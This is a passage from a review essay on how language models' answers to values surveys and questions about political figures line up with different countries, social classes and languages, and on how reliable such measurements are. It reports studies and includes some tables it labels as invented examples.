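Bladon and Bent suggest running their test on models with a saved copy from every stage, such as OLMo. It would be cheap and would show when a preference appears. But it would follow only one pretraining collection and one developer's post-training, so it couldn't show what would happen if either were different. For that, researchers would need to cross the two. They would pretrain one model mainly on American text and another mainly on Chinese text, make two copies of each, and give one copy American post-training and the other Chinese post-training. Here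 are some invented log-odds in favour of China:

| | American post-training | Chinese post-training |
|---|---|---|
| American pretraining text | −1.0 | +1.5 |
| Chinese pretraining text | −0.5 | +2.0 |

In this example, changing the post-training adds 2.5 and changing the pretraining text adds 0.5, so post-training matters more. The same four models could also answer Ceron and colleagues' policy questions, where the pattern might be reversed. The base models would need a test that works on them, such as Haller and colleagues' survey method. Researchers would also need to train each combination several times, because Yahia and colleagues found that chance differences between training runs can change some kinds of bias considerably.

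Smaller experiments of this type have given different answers for different traits. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) describes swapping the instruction data of two pretrained models and testing for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of reasoning. The biases mostly stayed with the pretrained model. Bhatia and colleagues used a similar design, training Llama and Qwen models on WildChat and on Alpaca, and found that stances on immigration mostly followed the fine-tuning data.

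In both cases the pretrained models came from different companies and differed in much more than their text. Yahia and colleagues avoided this problem by using 25 models that another team had trained on different mixes of text, with everything else the same. But those mixes all came from much the same large web collections, and none was designed to represent a different society. The missing step is to pretrain otherwise identical models on text from different countries. This would be expensive, but a university could probably afford it using models the size of those Yahia and colleagues used, about a billion parameters.

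## Whose values the answers match, and how far the tests can be trusted

Comparing base and chat models can show when a lean appeared, but not which people share it. To find that out, researchers give models survey questions that interviewers have asked thousands of people, then look for the country or group whose answers are most similar.

### Scores and maps

Most of these researchers use the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey about religion, family, work, politics and morality. Its questions and results have been public for decades, so current models have probably seen them in training. Partly for that reason, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, used the European Social Survey instead. They scored the agreement between one person and one model on one question as

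*A* = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options

Here are some invented answers to three of the survey's questions, in shortened form:

| Question | Scale | Person | Model | *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the government reduce income differences? | 1 to 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 − 2/5 = 0.60 |
| Can most people be trusted? | 0 to 10 | 3 | 7 | 1 − 4/11 = 0.64 |
| Are you like someone who values tradition? | 1 to 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 − 3/6 = 0.50 |

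The average of the three, 0.58, is the alignment score for this person and this model. A group's score is the average of its members' scores.

The score favours models that choose middle answers. If people's answers are spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores 0.76 on average, and one that always answers 1 scores 0.60. The two models with the highest overall scores in the study, Claude Opus 4.7 (0.745) and Mistral Large (0.708), also tended to pick the midpoint. A high score can therefore mean that a model avoids taking sides, so it is safer to compare how well one model matches different groups than to compare models with each other.

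The other common method puts countries and models on a map devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects the importance people give to religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end care more about tolerance, gender equality, political participation and quality of life.

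In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) calculated positions on the map from ten survey items. Suppose people worldwide rate the importance of God at 7.5 out of 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and a country's average is 4.5. The country is one standard deviation below the mean, so it scores +1 towards the secular end. Its position on the axis is the average of its scores on all of that axis's questions. A model's answers are scored the same way, and differences are measured as the straight-line distance between points.

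### The Western default

The first large comparison, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) by Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, covered only the United States. According to Nguyen and Ahmad's *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), the models' opinions disproportionately reflected those of left-leaning, educated and wealthy people. Durmus and other colleagues then extended the comparison to many countries, using questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. In 2024, Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map alongside 107 countries. All five landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which the researchers attributed to the training data.

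Nguyen and Ahmad repeated Tao's test in 2026 with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map all fell in its self-expression half, including four Chinese models. Nguyen and Ahmad take the Chinese models' positions as evidence against Tao's explanation. That conclusion seems premature, because Chinese developers probably also train on a lot of English web text, and the test was in English. Most of the 12 models were also small or old, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

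A model can be closer to Western countries than to others and still be far from all of them. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 106 models, including many older ones, with about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey. They measured the distance between models and countries on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition and self-direction. Most models were further from their nearest country than the two most different countries were from each other (a distance of 0.484). Most of the gap came from differences in the average answer, and the rest from differences in how much the answers varied. Of 21 models that the researchers examined more closely, 11 varied less in their answers than the population of any country.

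A model that gives extremely tolerant and individualistic answers will be closest to the countries at that end of the map, even if hardly anyone there would agree with it on everything. Similarly, a man who is 2.2 metres tall is closer in height to the average Dutchman than to the average Indonesian, but he isn't typical of the Netherlands. Text from Western countries could push a model towards tolerant and individualistic answers, but so could a developer that trains its model to sound open-minded and positive. Zhang and colleagues suspect both play a part.

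Current models' answers are also far from people's in absolute terms, although that distance is harder to interpret. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B to 101 World Values Survey questions with those of people in 13 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' English answers were 0.31 to 0.37 away from people's on average. But a single answer can't match a population of people who disagree with each other. If people's answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, the best single answer would still be 0.30 away from them by this measure.

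### Class, religion and country in Europe

Nearly all of this research compares models with whole countries, although a country's rich and poor, or its religious and non-religious people, often disagree. Wightman and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on which groups within a country the models match.

The researchers used interviews from 2023 and 2024 with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and selected 47 questions on subjects such as trust, income inequality, climate change, gay rights, gender equality and personal priorities. They tested ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, counting one Mistral model twice because they ran it at two levels of reasoning effort. They asked each model each question 20 times, in English and without a system prompt, and used its most common answer.

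People with more education and people with white-collar jobs had higher alignment scores, and scores rose with each level of income. People with doctorates scored noticeably higher than people with master's degrees. People who had financial difficulties in childhood or at the time of the interview scored lower, and the unemployed scored below average. Non-religious people scored higher than religious people, and people interested in politics scored higher than those who weren't.

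| Groups compared | Difference in score | In steps on a five-point question |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| Most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 | 0.19 |
| Women and men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

These are averages over the ten models, with the higher-scoring group first. Sweden had the highest score of any country and Bulgaria the lowest. The differences are small for any one question. On a five-point scale, a model's answer was about a fifth of a point further from people who struggled on their income than from people who lived comfortably. But the class differences were all in the same direction, and the pattern was similar across models from three continents.

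That consistency is evidence against "machine bias", the view that models misrepresent groups inconsistently and that which group they favour varies arbitrarily with the model and the topic. Boelaert and colleagues found this pattern in 2025, according to *Population Fidelity* (2026). Wightman and colleagues did find something similar for age. On average, the models matched the youngest and oldest people least well, but different models showed opposite patterns.

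#### How much country and class explain

Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ only because some have more graduates or fewer religious people. They reweighted the respondents so that every country had roughly the same mix of social groups, and the differences between countries hardly changed. For GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0249 to 0.0241.

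The researchers also tried to predict each person's alignment score. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation between people for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 15 to 22% for the other models. For every model, country explained at least about as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation, religion, age and gender. Country and these characteristics together explained between 27.8% (DeepSeek V4) and 42.8% (Claude Opus 4.7), so most of the variation was between people from the same country with similar social characteristics.

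The result depends on how values are measured. On 21 questions about personal priorities, such as being rich, being loyal to friends or following rules, country explained much less for the GPT and DeepSeek models and for Mistral Medium. Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers about current issues reflect a country's political climate and media as well as its people's basic values. Letting the effects of social position vary from country to country improved the predictions only moderately, so the class pattern is probably much the same across Europe.

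#### Why richer people match better

The inheritance argument is one explanation. Educated and well-off people write more of the text that developers collect, and the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer, better-educated areas. But other results in the study fit this explanation less well. People who spent the most time online matched the models better than average, which would make sense if they wrote more of the training text, but so did people who spent the least time online. People on farms and in the countryside matched better than people in big cities or suburbs.

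Post-training could also produce a class gap even if no developer thought about class. Several questions were about gay rights and gender equality, and on these most models declined to answer or supported equality. People with traditional views would therefore score lower, which Wightman and colleagues think may explain the gaps by religion and gender. It could also explain part of the gap by education, if graduates are more liberal on these questions. The published averages compare one characteristic at a time, so they can't show how much of the income gap would remain among people with the same education and religion.

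#### Models that decline to answer

The models differed widely in how often they refused or gave an unusable answer:

| Model | Refused or unusable |
|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 9.5% or 11.2%, depending on reasoning effort |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% |

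Refusal rates vary so much within one company that a developer's home country can't be the main reason. They also depend on the subject. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which answered almost everything here, refused a third of the questions about governments and leaders in the 37-country audit by Waight and colleagues.

To compare the models fairly, Wightman and colleagues dropped eight questions that at least one model had never answered. One asked people to place themselves between left and right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. People also skipped these two more than any others, at 14.9% and 13.2%. Dropping them probably makes the models look less partisan than they are, because the questions models avoid tend to be the most divisive.

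### Countries whose values change

Bender and colleagues warned that models trained on older text would keep older norms. Daryani and colleagues tested a related question, whether models' answers capture how national values have changed. They took survey results from 40 countries, each surveyed at least three times between about 1999 and 2023, and compared them with the answers of four models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8.

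The models had to estimate what share of a country's adults would pick each answer, which tests their knowledge of a population rather than their own opinions. The two tasks give different results. When Wedgwood and colleagues told GPT-5.4 only that the user came from a given country, its average distance from that country's people was 0.336. When they asked it to predict how a person from that country would answer, the distance fell to 0.270. A model could therefore predict a country's answers well and still give most users answers that few people there would give.

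When the prompt named a country, the models placed it roughly where the latest survey did. The average error ranged from 0.15 for Gemini to 0.24 for Qwen, while a typical country is 0.40 from the centre of the map. Claude, GPT and Qwen placed countries slightly too far towards self-expression, but Gemini did not. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 away from the country positions.

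Four of the five largest errors were in East and Southeast Asia: Thailand, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Iran had the smallest error. Most of the countries with large errors have plenty of online text in their own languages, so the amount of text alone doesn't determine how closely a model's answers match a society's values.

#### Behind the times

When the prompt gave no year, the models' answers resembled surveys that were on average 4.5 years (Gemini) to 7 years (Claude) older than the latest one. The method probably exaggerates this lag. Daryani and colleagues matched each answer to the closest survey of that country, and the match could be earlier than the latest survey but not later, so random errors can only add to the average lag. When the researchers averaged over countries first, the latest survey was the best match for every model. But it was the best match for only 36% of individual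 countries with Claude and 42% with GPT, compared with about 57% with the other two models.

The evidence that models flatten change is stronger. Ten countries, including Germany, Brazil and Turkey, had moved steadily in one direction. When the prompts named each survey year, the models typically reproduced only 45% (Claude) to 68% (Qwen) of that movement. All four models also overstated movement in the four countries that had hardly changed. Most countries in the sample had moved towards secular and self-expression values, so a model could get the direction right by applying the same pattern of modernisation to every society. To check for this, the researchers shuffled each model's period-to-period changes. Only Gemini's original sequence matched the real timing better than its shuffled version in every variant of the test.

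The models had even more trouble reproducing reversals. In six countries (India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe), values had moved one way and then turned back. With four models, that made 24 cases. The models' answers turned sharply at the right time in seven of them, and moved at least half as far as the real values in only four of those seven. For Zimbabwe, Claude's answers turned at the right time but moved 19% as far as the real values.

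The models may still have learned the history, and a different prompt might bring it out. Naming the latest survey year made almost no difference to the answers. The test was about knowledge, so these failures don't show that a model's own values are out of date. But a student who asks how attitudes in India have changed since 2000 may well get a smoother story than the surveys support.

### How much the answers depend on the test

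All these results assume that a model's answer to a survey question says something stable about the model. Nguyen and Ahmad checked this by asking each of their 12 models the same ten questions with 30 different system prompts. The prompts were neutral, friendly or combative in tone, and described the respondent in slightly different words, such as "an average human being" or "a typical person". They also repeated one prompt ten times to measure random variation. For each model and question they then calculated

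noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed is the standard deviation of the answers over repeats, σ_prompt is the standard deviation over prompts, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the different models' average answers. Suppose a model's answers vary by 0.3 over repeats and 0.9 over prompts, while the models' averages vary by 1.0. The ratio is 1.2, so rewording and chance move this model more than a typical difference between models.

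The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question for which it could be calculated (42%). A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but moved Qwen2.5-3B, another small model, by only 0.1. Newer models' answers varied too. Asked in 30 prompts to rate how justifiable homosexuality is from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an answer different from its first to 25 of the other 29. That count overstates the variation, since even a change from 9 to 10 counts as different, and the standard deviation was 1.2 points.

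A high ratio means only that the test can't distinguish between models. If all 12 models rated homosexuality between 7 and 9, σ_culture would be small and the ratio high, but the ratings would still show that all the models were more tolerant than people in most countries.

Small changes in wording can also affect the results. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because one model refused the survey's own question about how important God is. When they went back to the survey's wording, the median ratio for that question fell from 1.45 to 0.95, but the model's refusals returned. They also cite *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), in which Khan and colleagues tested five leading models and found that the results were unstable, that a model's closeness to a culture on some questions didn't predict its closeness on others, and that prompts couldn't reliably make a model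 represent a particular culture.

People's answers also change with the wording and order of questions. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) argues that a model's answers should still not change drastically when a question's meaning stays the same, because otherwise they can't reliably represent its values. In an experiment on affordable housing, *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found that question order changed the results for four open models, while the change for people was too small to distinguish from zero. The study did not directly compare the models' changes with people's.

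#### Habits that look like values

A model may favour an answer because of its position or label. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews examples from older models. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, one Llama model chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. In another experiment, GPT-4 picked the same position up to 92% of the time.

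Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, measured how much such habits matter in personality tests. These tests often include pairs of opposite statements, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". Suppose a person rates the first 4 out of 5 and the second 2. The answers agree with each other, and the person is a worrier. A model that rates both 4 has told us only that it tends to agree. With a scale midpoint of *m*, an average answer of *F* to the statements about worry and of *R* to the opposite ones, the two parts are

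trait = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

habit = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

The person gets a trait score of 4 and a habit score of 0, while the model gets a neutral trait score of 3 and a habit score of 1.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item test to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Habits of answering, such as a tendency to agree, accounted for 81 to 90% of the differences between models, against 9 to 16% of those between people. These habits were weaker in the ten commercial models but did not disappear. The test covered personality and attitudes to risk, not political or moral values, so the percentages may not carry over to value surveys, but the same problem can arise there. For all 21 questions about personal priorities in the European Social Survey, respondents rate how much they are like a person who values something. No question reverses the scale, so a model that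 tends to agree would seem to value both tradition and adventure.

The choice of method adds further uncertainty. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) tested models on the World Values Survey in three languages and five countries. How similar a model appeared to people depended on whether it reasoned before answering, and on whether it gave its most likely answer or a randomly sampled one. Two common measures of similarity also agreed only weakly. Such measures can disagree when, for example, half a country answers 1 and the other half 5. A model that always answers 3 then matches the average perfectly, although nobody in the country gave that answer.

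#### From surveys to ordinary use

People usually ask chatbots for advice, summaries and essays, not to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, and a model's survey answers may be a poor guide to what it writes for them. *STONIC* (2026) describes a test of 35 versions of open models on 5,144 everyday situations, in which the models endorsed statements, chose between options or wrote freely. Didenko and colleagues report that a model's ranking of values in a standard questionnaire had almost no relation to the ranking in its free writing, with a median correlation of 0.04 across the 14 versions that could be compared. They also cite work in which models' expressed values correlated below 0.3 with their decisions in a donation task.

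Tests with fixed options also rule out the balanced reply that, as Tam pointed out, a chat model would normally give. When researchers who had built an earlier value test let GPT-4 answer freely in six cases, five of the replies took no side.

### Attempts at better tests

One reply to these criticisms is to repeat each question many times. This helps with a model such as DeepSeek V4, which gave the same answer all 20 times to only 15% of the questions Wightman and colleagues asked. It helps much less with Claude Opus 4.6, which gave the same answer every time to 77% of them. Repeating a question also doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In one analysis that Didenko and colleagues cite, going from 1 to 20 repeats raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365.

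A better use of the same effort is to vary the wording and the order of the options, then average the results. Ceron and colleagues did this with 72 versions of each political statement. Averaging cancels out habits that depend on one phrasing, but it can't remove a model's tendency to agree with every version. Correcting for that tendency requires statements that take opposite positions.

Asking a model for the percentage of people who would choose each option, as Daryani and colleagues did, also seems to make the results less sensitive to wording. In a study they cite, the percentages from original and altered prompts had correlations above 0.96. But this method measures the information a model has about a population, not the answers it gives users by default.

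Other researchers replace survey questions with concrete decisions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), rewording the prompts changed models' scores on a standard values questionnaire by 9.3% on average, but changed their decisions in realistic scenarios by only 2.5%. Didenko and colleagues built a test from 224 scenarios and ran it on 20 models. Each scenario offers two reasonable options, one of them more secular or more supportive of personal freedom. The scenarios systematically vary the topic and the role the model plays.

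The models picked the more secular or freedom-minded option 80% of the time when their role was to judge someone else's behaviour, but only 57% of the time when it was to act on a user's behalf. The models' ranking was more stable than their scores, and was more consistent across roles, topics, languages and sampling temperatures than chance would produce. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role, but some models in the middle of the ranking moved by as many as 15 places out of 20.

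Even the stable part of the ranking could reflect the order of the options. In 91.5% of the scenarios where a simple word-based check could tell which option was which, the secular or freedom-minded one came second, and the main test never reversed the order. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore score high in every role and language. Didenko and colleagues report that a small pilot found no substantial effect of order, but they kept no record of its size, and they plan to rerun the test with the order balanced.

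Free-text tasks come closest to ordinary use. Researchers can, for instance, ask a model to describe political figures and then rate how favourable the descriptions are. If a model does the rating, its own lean can affect the result.

### Which findings survive

The broad lean towards tolerant, secular and individualistic answers is the best-supported finding. It appears across different surveys, questions and scoring methods. Random noise would scatter models in every direction, and Meyer and colleagues found that response habits also push different models in different directions, so neither can easily explain a lean that so many models share. "Western" is a reasonable label for the countries whose answers are closest to the models', but many models lean further in this direction than any country's population.

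A single model's exact position on a cultural map is much less trustworthy. A claim such as "this model has Dutch values" should at least come with the range of positions the model takes when the questions are reworded. The same goes for small differences between models, especially if the models differ in how often they refuse to answer or choose the middle of a scale.

The class gaps in Europe have been only partly tested. Wightman and colleagues recalculated their results 5,000 times with random samples of both the respondents and the models' repeated answers. The models' overall scores shifted, but the differences between social groups stayed about the same. However, they used only one wording for each question and asked it only in English. Repeating the survey with reworded prompts like Nguyen and Ahmad's would take little work and would show whether the gaps persist when the wording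 changes. It would take a different study to find out whether a Bulgarian factory worker who asks for advice about a strike or a divorce gets an answer further from her values than a Swedish professor does.

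## How the language of the question and the developer's country change the answer

A Bulgarian factory worker would probably ask a chatbot for advice in Bulgarian, but Wightman and colleagues asked their survey questions in English. This matters because the same model can take different political positions in different languages. Models from different countries also differ, though it is much harder to find out why.

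### Why one model can give several answers

When a question is in Chinese, a language model can best predict the next words from Chinese text. Different people wrote the Chinese and the English text, under different press laws and for different readers. Suppose 70% of the Chinese passages about a politician are favourable, but only 30% of the English ones. A model that learned the two languages separately would describe the politician favourably 70% of the time in Chinese and 30% in English. A model that pooled equal amounts of text from both would do so 50% of the time in either language.

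Research on factual questions suggests that real models are somewhere in between. von Rad, Arts and colleagues (2026), in *PolyFact*, note that models trained mostly on English often fail to state in other languages what they have learned. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that models recall more facts if they switch languages while working on an answer, because some facts are accessible in one language but latent in another. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) found that answers also vary more from run to run in languages with little text online, so not every inconsistency is a gap in knowledge.

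According to *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), a key factor in a model's consistency across languages is whether it represents the same person or thing alike in each one. Jimmy Lai, a Hong Kong newspaper publisher and critic of China's government, is called Li Zhiying in Mandarin. A model that only weakly connects the two names could draw on different descriptions of him depending on which name the question uses.

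Models' opinions also seem to vary by language, and this was already true of models without chat training. *Quantifying gender bias towards politicians in cross-lingual language models*, an older study of 250,000 politicians in seven languages, found that pretrained models' stance towards the politicians depended heavily on the language.

Post-training could widen or narrow such gaps. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) argues that companies have the strongest incentive to manage political answers in English, because regulators, benchmarks and academics focus on English most. The paper has no data on what companies spend on each language, so this is a conjecture.

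### How 19 models describe 3,991 people

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues made the broadest comparison of languages and developers in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026; preprint 2024). They chose 3,991 politically relevant people from a database based on Wikipedia. All were born after 1850 and had a Wikipedia summary in each of the UN's six official languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. In late 2024 the researchers asked 19 models about every person, using whichever of the six languages each model supported.

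The study first gave a model a plain request, such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden", with no hint that anyone would examine its tone. In a new conversation, the same model read its own description, now attributed to "someone", and judged what the writer probably thought of Snowden, from "very negative" to "very positive". Claude rated its own description as neutral. Attributing the text to someone else made models less likely to refuse.

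The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each description with the person's Wikipedia summary and discarded descriptions that didn't match. After this and other checks, 257,417 of the 307,307 responses remained. The checks also removed refusals, so the results don't cover people whom a model would not discuss.

The method can't separate how warmly a model describes a person from how generously it rates the description. If a model rates texts more generously in Chinese, a person will seem to get a better description in Chinese even if the description in another language is equally warm. The researchers decided against having one model rate everything, because that model's own politics would then affect every result.

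#### Tags and axes

To link each person to political positions, the researchers had GPT-4 read the person's English Wikipedia summary and assign tags from a list of 61, adapted from a scheme that political scientists use to classify party manifestos. Each tag marks either support or opposition, so supporters and opponents of the European Union have different tags. Snowden's tags covered freedom, human rights and civic-mindedness. Nobody systematically checked the tags, and an English summary may describe a person differently from a Chinese or Arabic one.

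The researchers converted the ratings to numbers from 0 to 1 and averaged them by tag, which gave each combination of model and language 61 scores. They then used principal component analysis to find the axes along which these sets of scores differed most. The first axis accounts for 54.7% of the variation and runs from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. The second accounts for 11.3% and runs from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power. The axis names are the researchers' interpretation, and the two axes leave about a third of the variation unexplained.

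Models prompted in English, French or Spanish fell towards the progressive end of the first axis, while those prompted in the other three languages fell towards the nationalist end. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end, and the Arabic-oriented models Jais and Silma were at the nationalist extreme. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier in French and Spanish. It also gave unusually many "very negative" ratings, so its position may partly reflect how it uses the scale.

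#### Differences between languages

The comparisons between languages are relative, because average ratings were higher in Arabic and Chinese than in the other languages. The researchers subtracted each tag's average and then each language's average. Here is an invented example with two tags and two languages:

| | Raw score, Chinese | Raw score, English | Relative score, Chinese | Relative score, English |
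|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marxists | 0.70 | 0.55 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| Environmentalists | 0.80 | 0.75 | −0.025 | +0.025 |

In this example, English relatively favours environmentalists, although they got higher ratings in Chinese.

On this relative measure, answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar and favoured people associated with human rights, equality, minorities and the environment. English was the most central of the three. Answers in Chinese favoured China's supporters, those in Russian were more critical of the West, and those in Arabic favoured advocates of free markets.

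The first version of the study, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), compared only Chinese and English. Lai and other opponents of mainland China got clearly better ratings in English, while Deng Xiaoping got better ratings in Chinese. Ayman al-Zawahiri, the al-Qaeda leader, also got higher ratings in English, which does not fit a political explanation.

#### Differences between developers

Buyl and colleagues grouped the models by region and found that models from Western countries were relatively favourable to people who stood for human rights, equality and multiculturalism. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were relatively negative about these people. Russian models were relatively favourable to supporters of Russia and of nationalisation, and Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents.

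This comparison partly reflects differences between languages. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, and the two Arab models only in Arabic and English, while Claude and GPT-4o answered in all six languages. Half of the Russian models' answers were in Russian, which would make them look more Russian even if the developer's country had no effect.

The first version avoided this problem by comparing Western and non-Western models in English only, and still found differences. Western models gave more favorable assessments of critics of China and people associated with civil liberties, while non-Western models favored those associated with central control, law and order, and Russia. But the non-Western models came from just three companies: Alibaba, Baidu and the Emirati firm G42.

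Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was more favourable to those associated with central planning. These two also fell on opposite sides of the Chinese group in how much they supported the United States and Europe over China and Russia. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba wants to compete abroad.

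All these models are now about two years old, so the rankings of particular companies may well have changed.

### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, asked more directly whether the language or the developer's country matters more. They took 30 issues about the United States from Chinese news, such as American policy on Taiwan, and 30 about China from American news, such as censorship in China's entertainment industry. They put each issue into 100 writing requests of the kind users make, such as requests for a letter to a boss or the plot of a novel. Each issue was framed in three ways and each request was written in two languages, giving 36,000 prompts per model. Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose labels had agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 500, then classified the models' texts as favourable, neutral or critical.

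The table gives the percentage of favourable texts minus the percentage of critical ones, calculated from the published results:

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22 | +13 | +12 | +19 |
| Llama-3.3 | −28 | −11 | +3 | +8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18 | +23 | −6 | −14 |
| Qwen-3 | −14 | +28 | −6 | −16 |

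On issues about China, switching from English to Chinese made every model more favourable, and in English the American and Chinese models were fairly close. On issues about the United States, the developer's country mattered more. The gap between American and Chinese models was more than twice as large in Chinese as in English, so the two factors reinforced each other.

To compare the two effects issue by issue, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If *p* and *q* are the shares of texts with each label in two sets, and *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, then

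JSD = ½ Σ *p* log(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log(*q*/*m*)

The measure is zero when the two sets have the same mix of labels, and it grows as they differ. Across the 60 issues it averaged 0.0663 between languages and 0.0559 between American and Chinese models, so the effect of language was about a fifth larger. Language mattered most on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance, where GPT-4o-mini was mostly neutral in English and mostly supportive in Chinese. The developer's country mattered more on subjects such as American economic policy and influence in Latin America.

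They conclude that English prompts favour the United States and Chinese prompts favour China. The totals support the claim about Chinese prompts better than the claim about English ones, since the two American models were more favourable on American issues in Chinese than in English. The choice of issues may explain this. The American list includes closer ties between China and Russia "in opposition to the U.S.", and a text in favour of those ties is not pro-American. A lean towards one country is therefore easier to see in single issues than in the totals.

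The study included only two models from each country, so a different choice of models could easily change which effect is larger. Lim and Röttger call their findings about origin descriptive because they could not separate the effect of a model's country from the effects of its training data and post-training.

### Whether each language carries its speakers' opinions

A model's answers in a language don't seem to consistently follow the views of the people who write in it, as they should if those views caused its answers to differ between languages.

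German and French speakers in Switzerland often vote differently in the same referendum. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) reports an experiment that asked models, in four languages, how they would vote in past Swiss referendums. The gap between a model's German and French answers did not correlate significantly with the real gap between German- and French-speaking cantons (correlation −0.23, *p* = 0.11). GPT-5.4 gave nearly the same answers in all four languages, while Mistral's and Llama's answers varied greatly with the language. The test is a little unfair, since most French text online comes from outside Switzerland.

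The same change of language can move models in opposite directions. Levy Yeyati and colleagues gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire that places people on a social scale and on an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Switching from English to French moved GPT-3.5 to the right on the economic scale, from −5.7 to −0.9, but moved GPT-5.2 to the left, from −5.7 to −7.4. French opinion alone can't explain both shifts. When the researchers ranked the models in Spanish or French instead of English, four or five of the ten pairs of models changed order, though some of these models had nearly equal scores in English.

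Poor translation could explain these shifts, so they had the questionnaire translated again by machine. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently, but 12 of the 13 clearest shifts remained. They also cite work by Weeber and others that found very few differences among five Western European languages, which fits the close resemblance between English, French and Spanish in the study of political figures. In another study they describe, changing the language moved models' positions about two and a half times as far as telling them to answer as a person of another nationality. An English prompt that mentions the user's country is therefore a poor substitute for asking in the user's language.

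Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, such as immigration, democracy and public transport. For each topic in each language, every model wrote ten passages for one side, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers then measured where the responses to neutral requests fell between the same model's passages for and against.

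Most of the variation (88%) was between passages by the same model in the same language on the same topic, and came mainly from the wording of the request. Language explained about 7% of all the variation, topic about 3%, and the choice of model between 1 and 2%. The effect of language depended almost entirely on the topic, so no language was consistently more conservative than another.

The models also shared much of this pattern. The average of ten models predicted the eleventh's results with a correlation of 0.61, which suggests a common cause rather than separate decisions by nine companies. That cause could be the text in each language, but neither cultural values nor a division of the world into civilisations matched the pattern better than chance. It could be the translations, because all the models received the same ones. Replacing one word of the request with a near-synonym moved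 the neutral point by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.28 for changing the language and 0.09 for changing the model.

A difference in a model's answers between languages is not enough to show that the model has taken on a public's opinions. The case is strongest for governments and national rivalries, where the text in each language identifiably favors one side, and much weaker for topics such as public transport or healthcare.

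### "The ideology of their creators"

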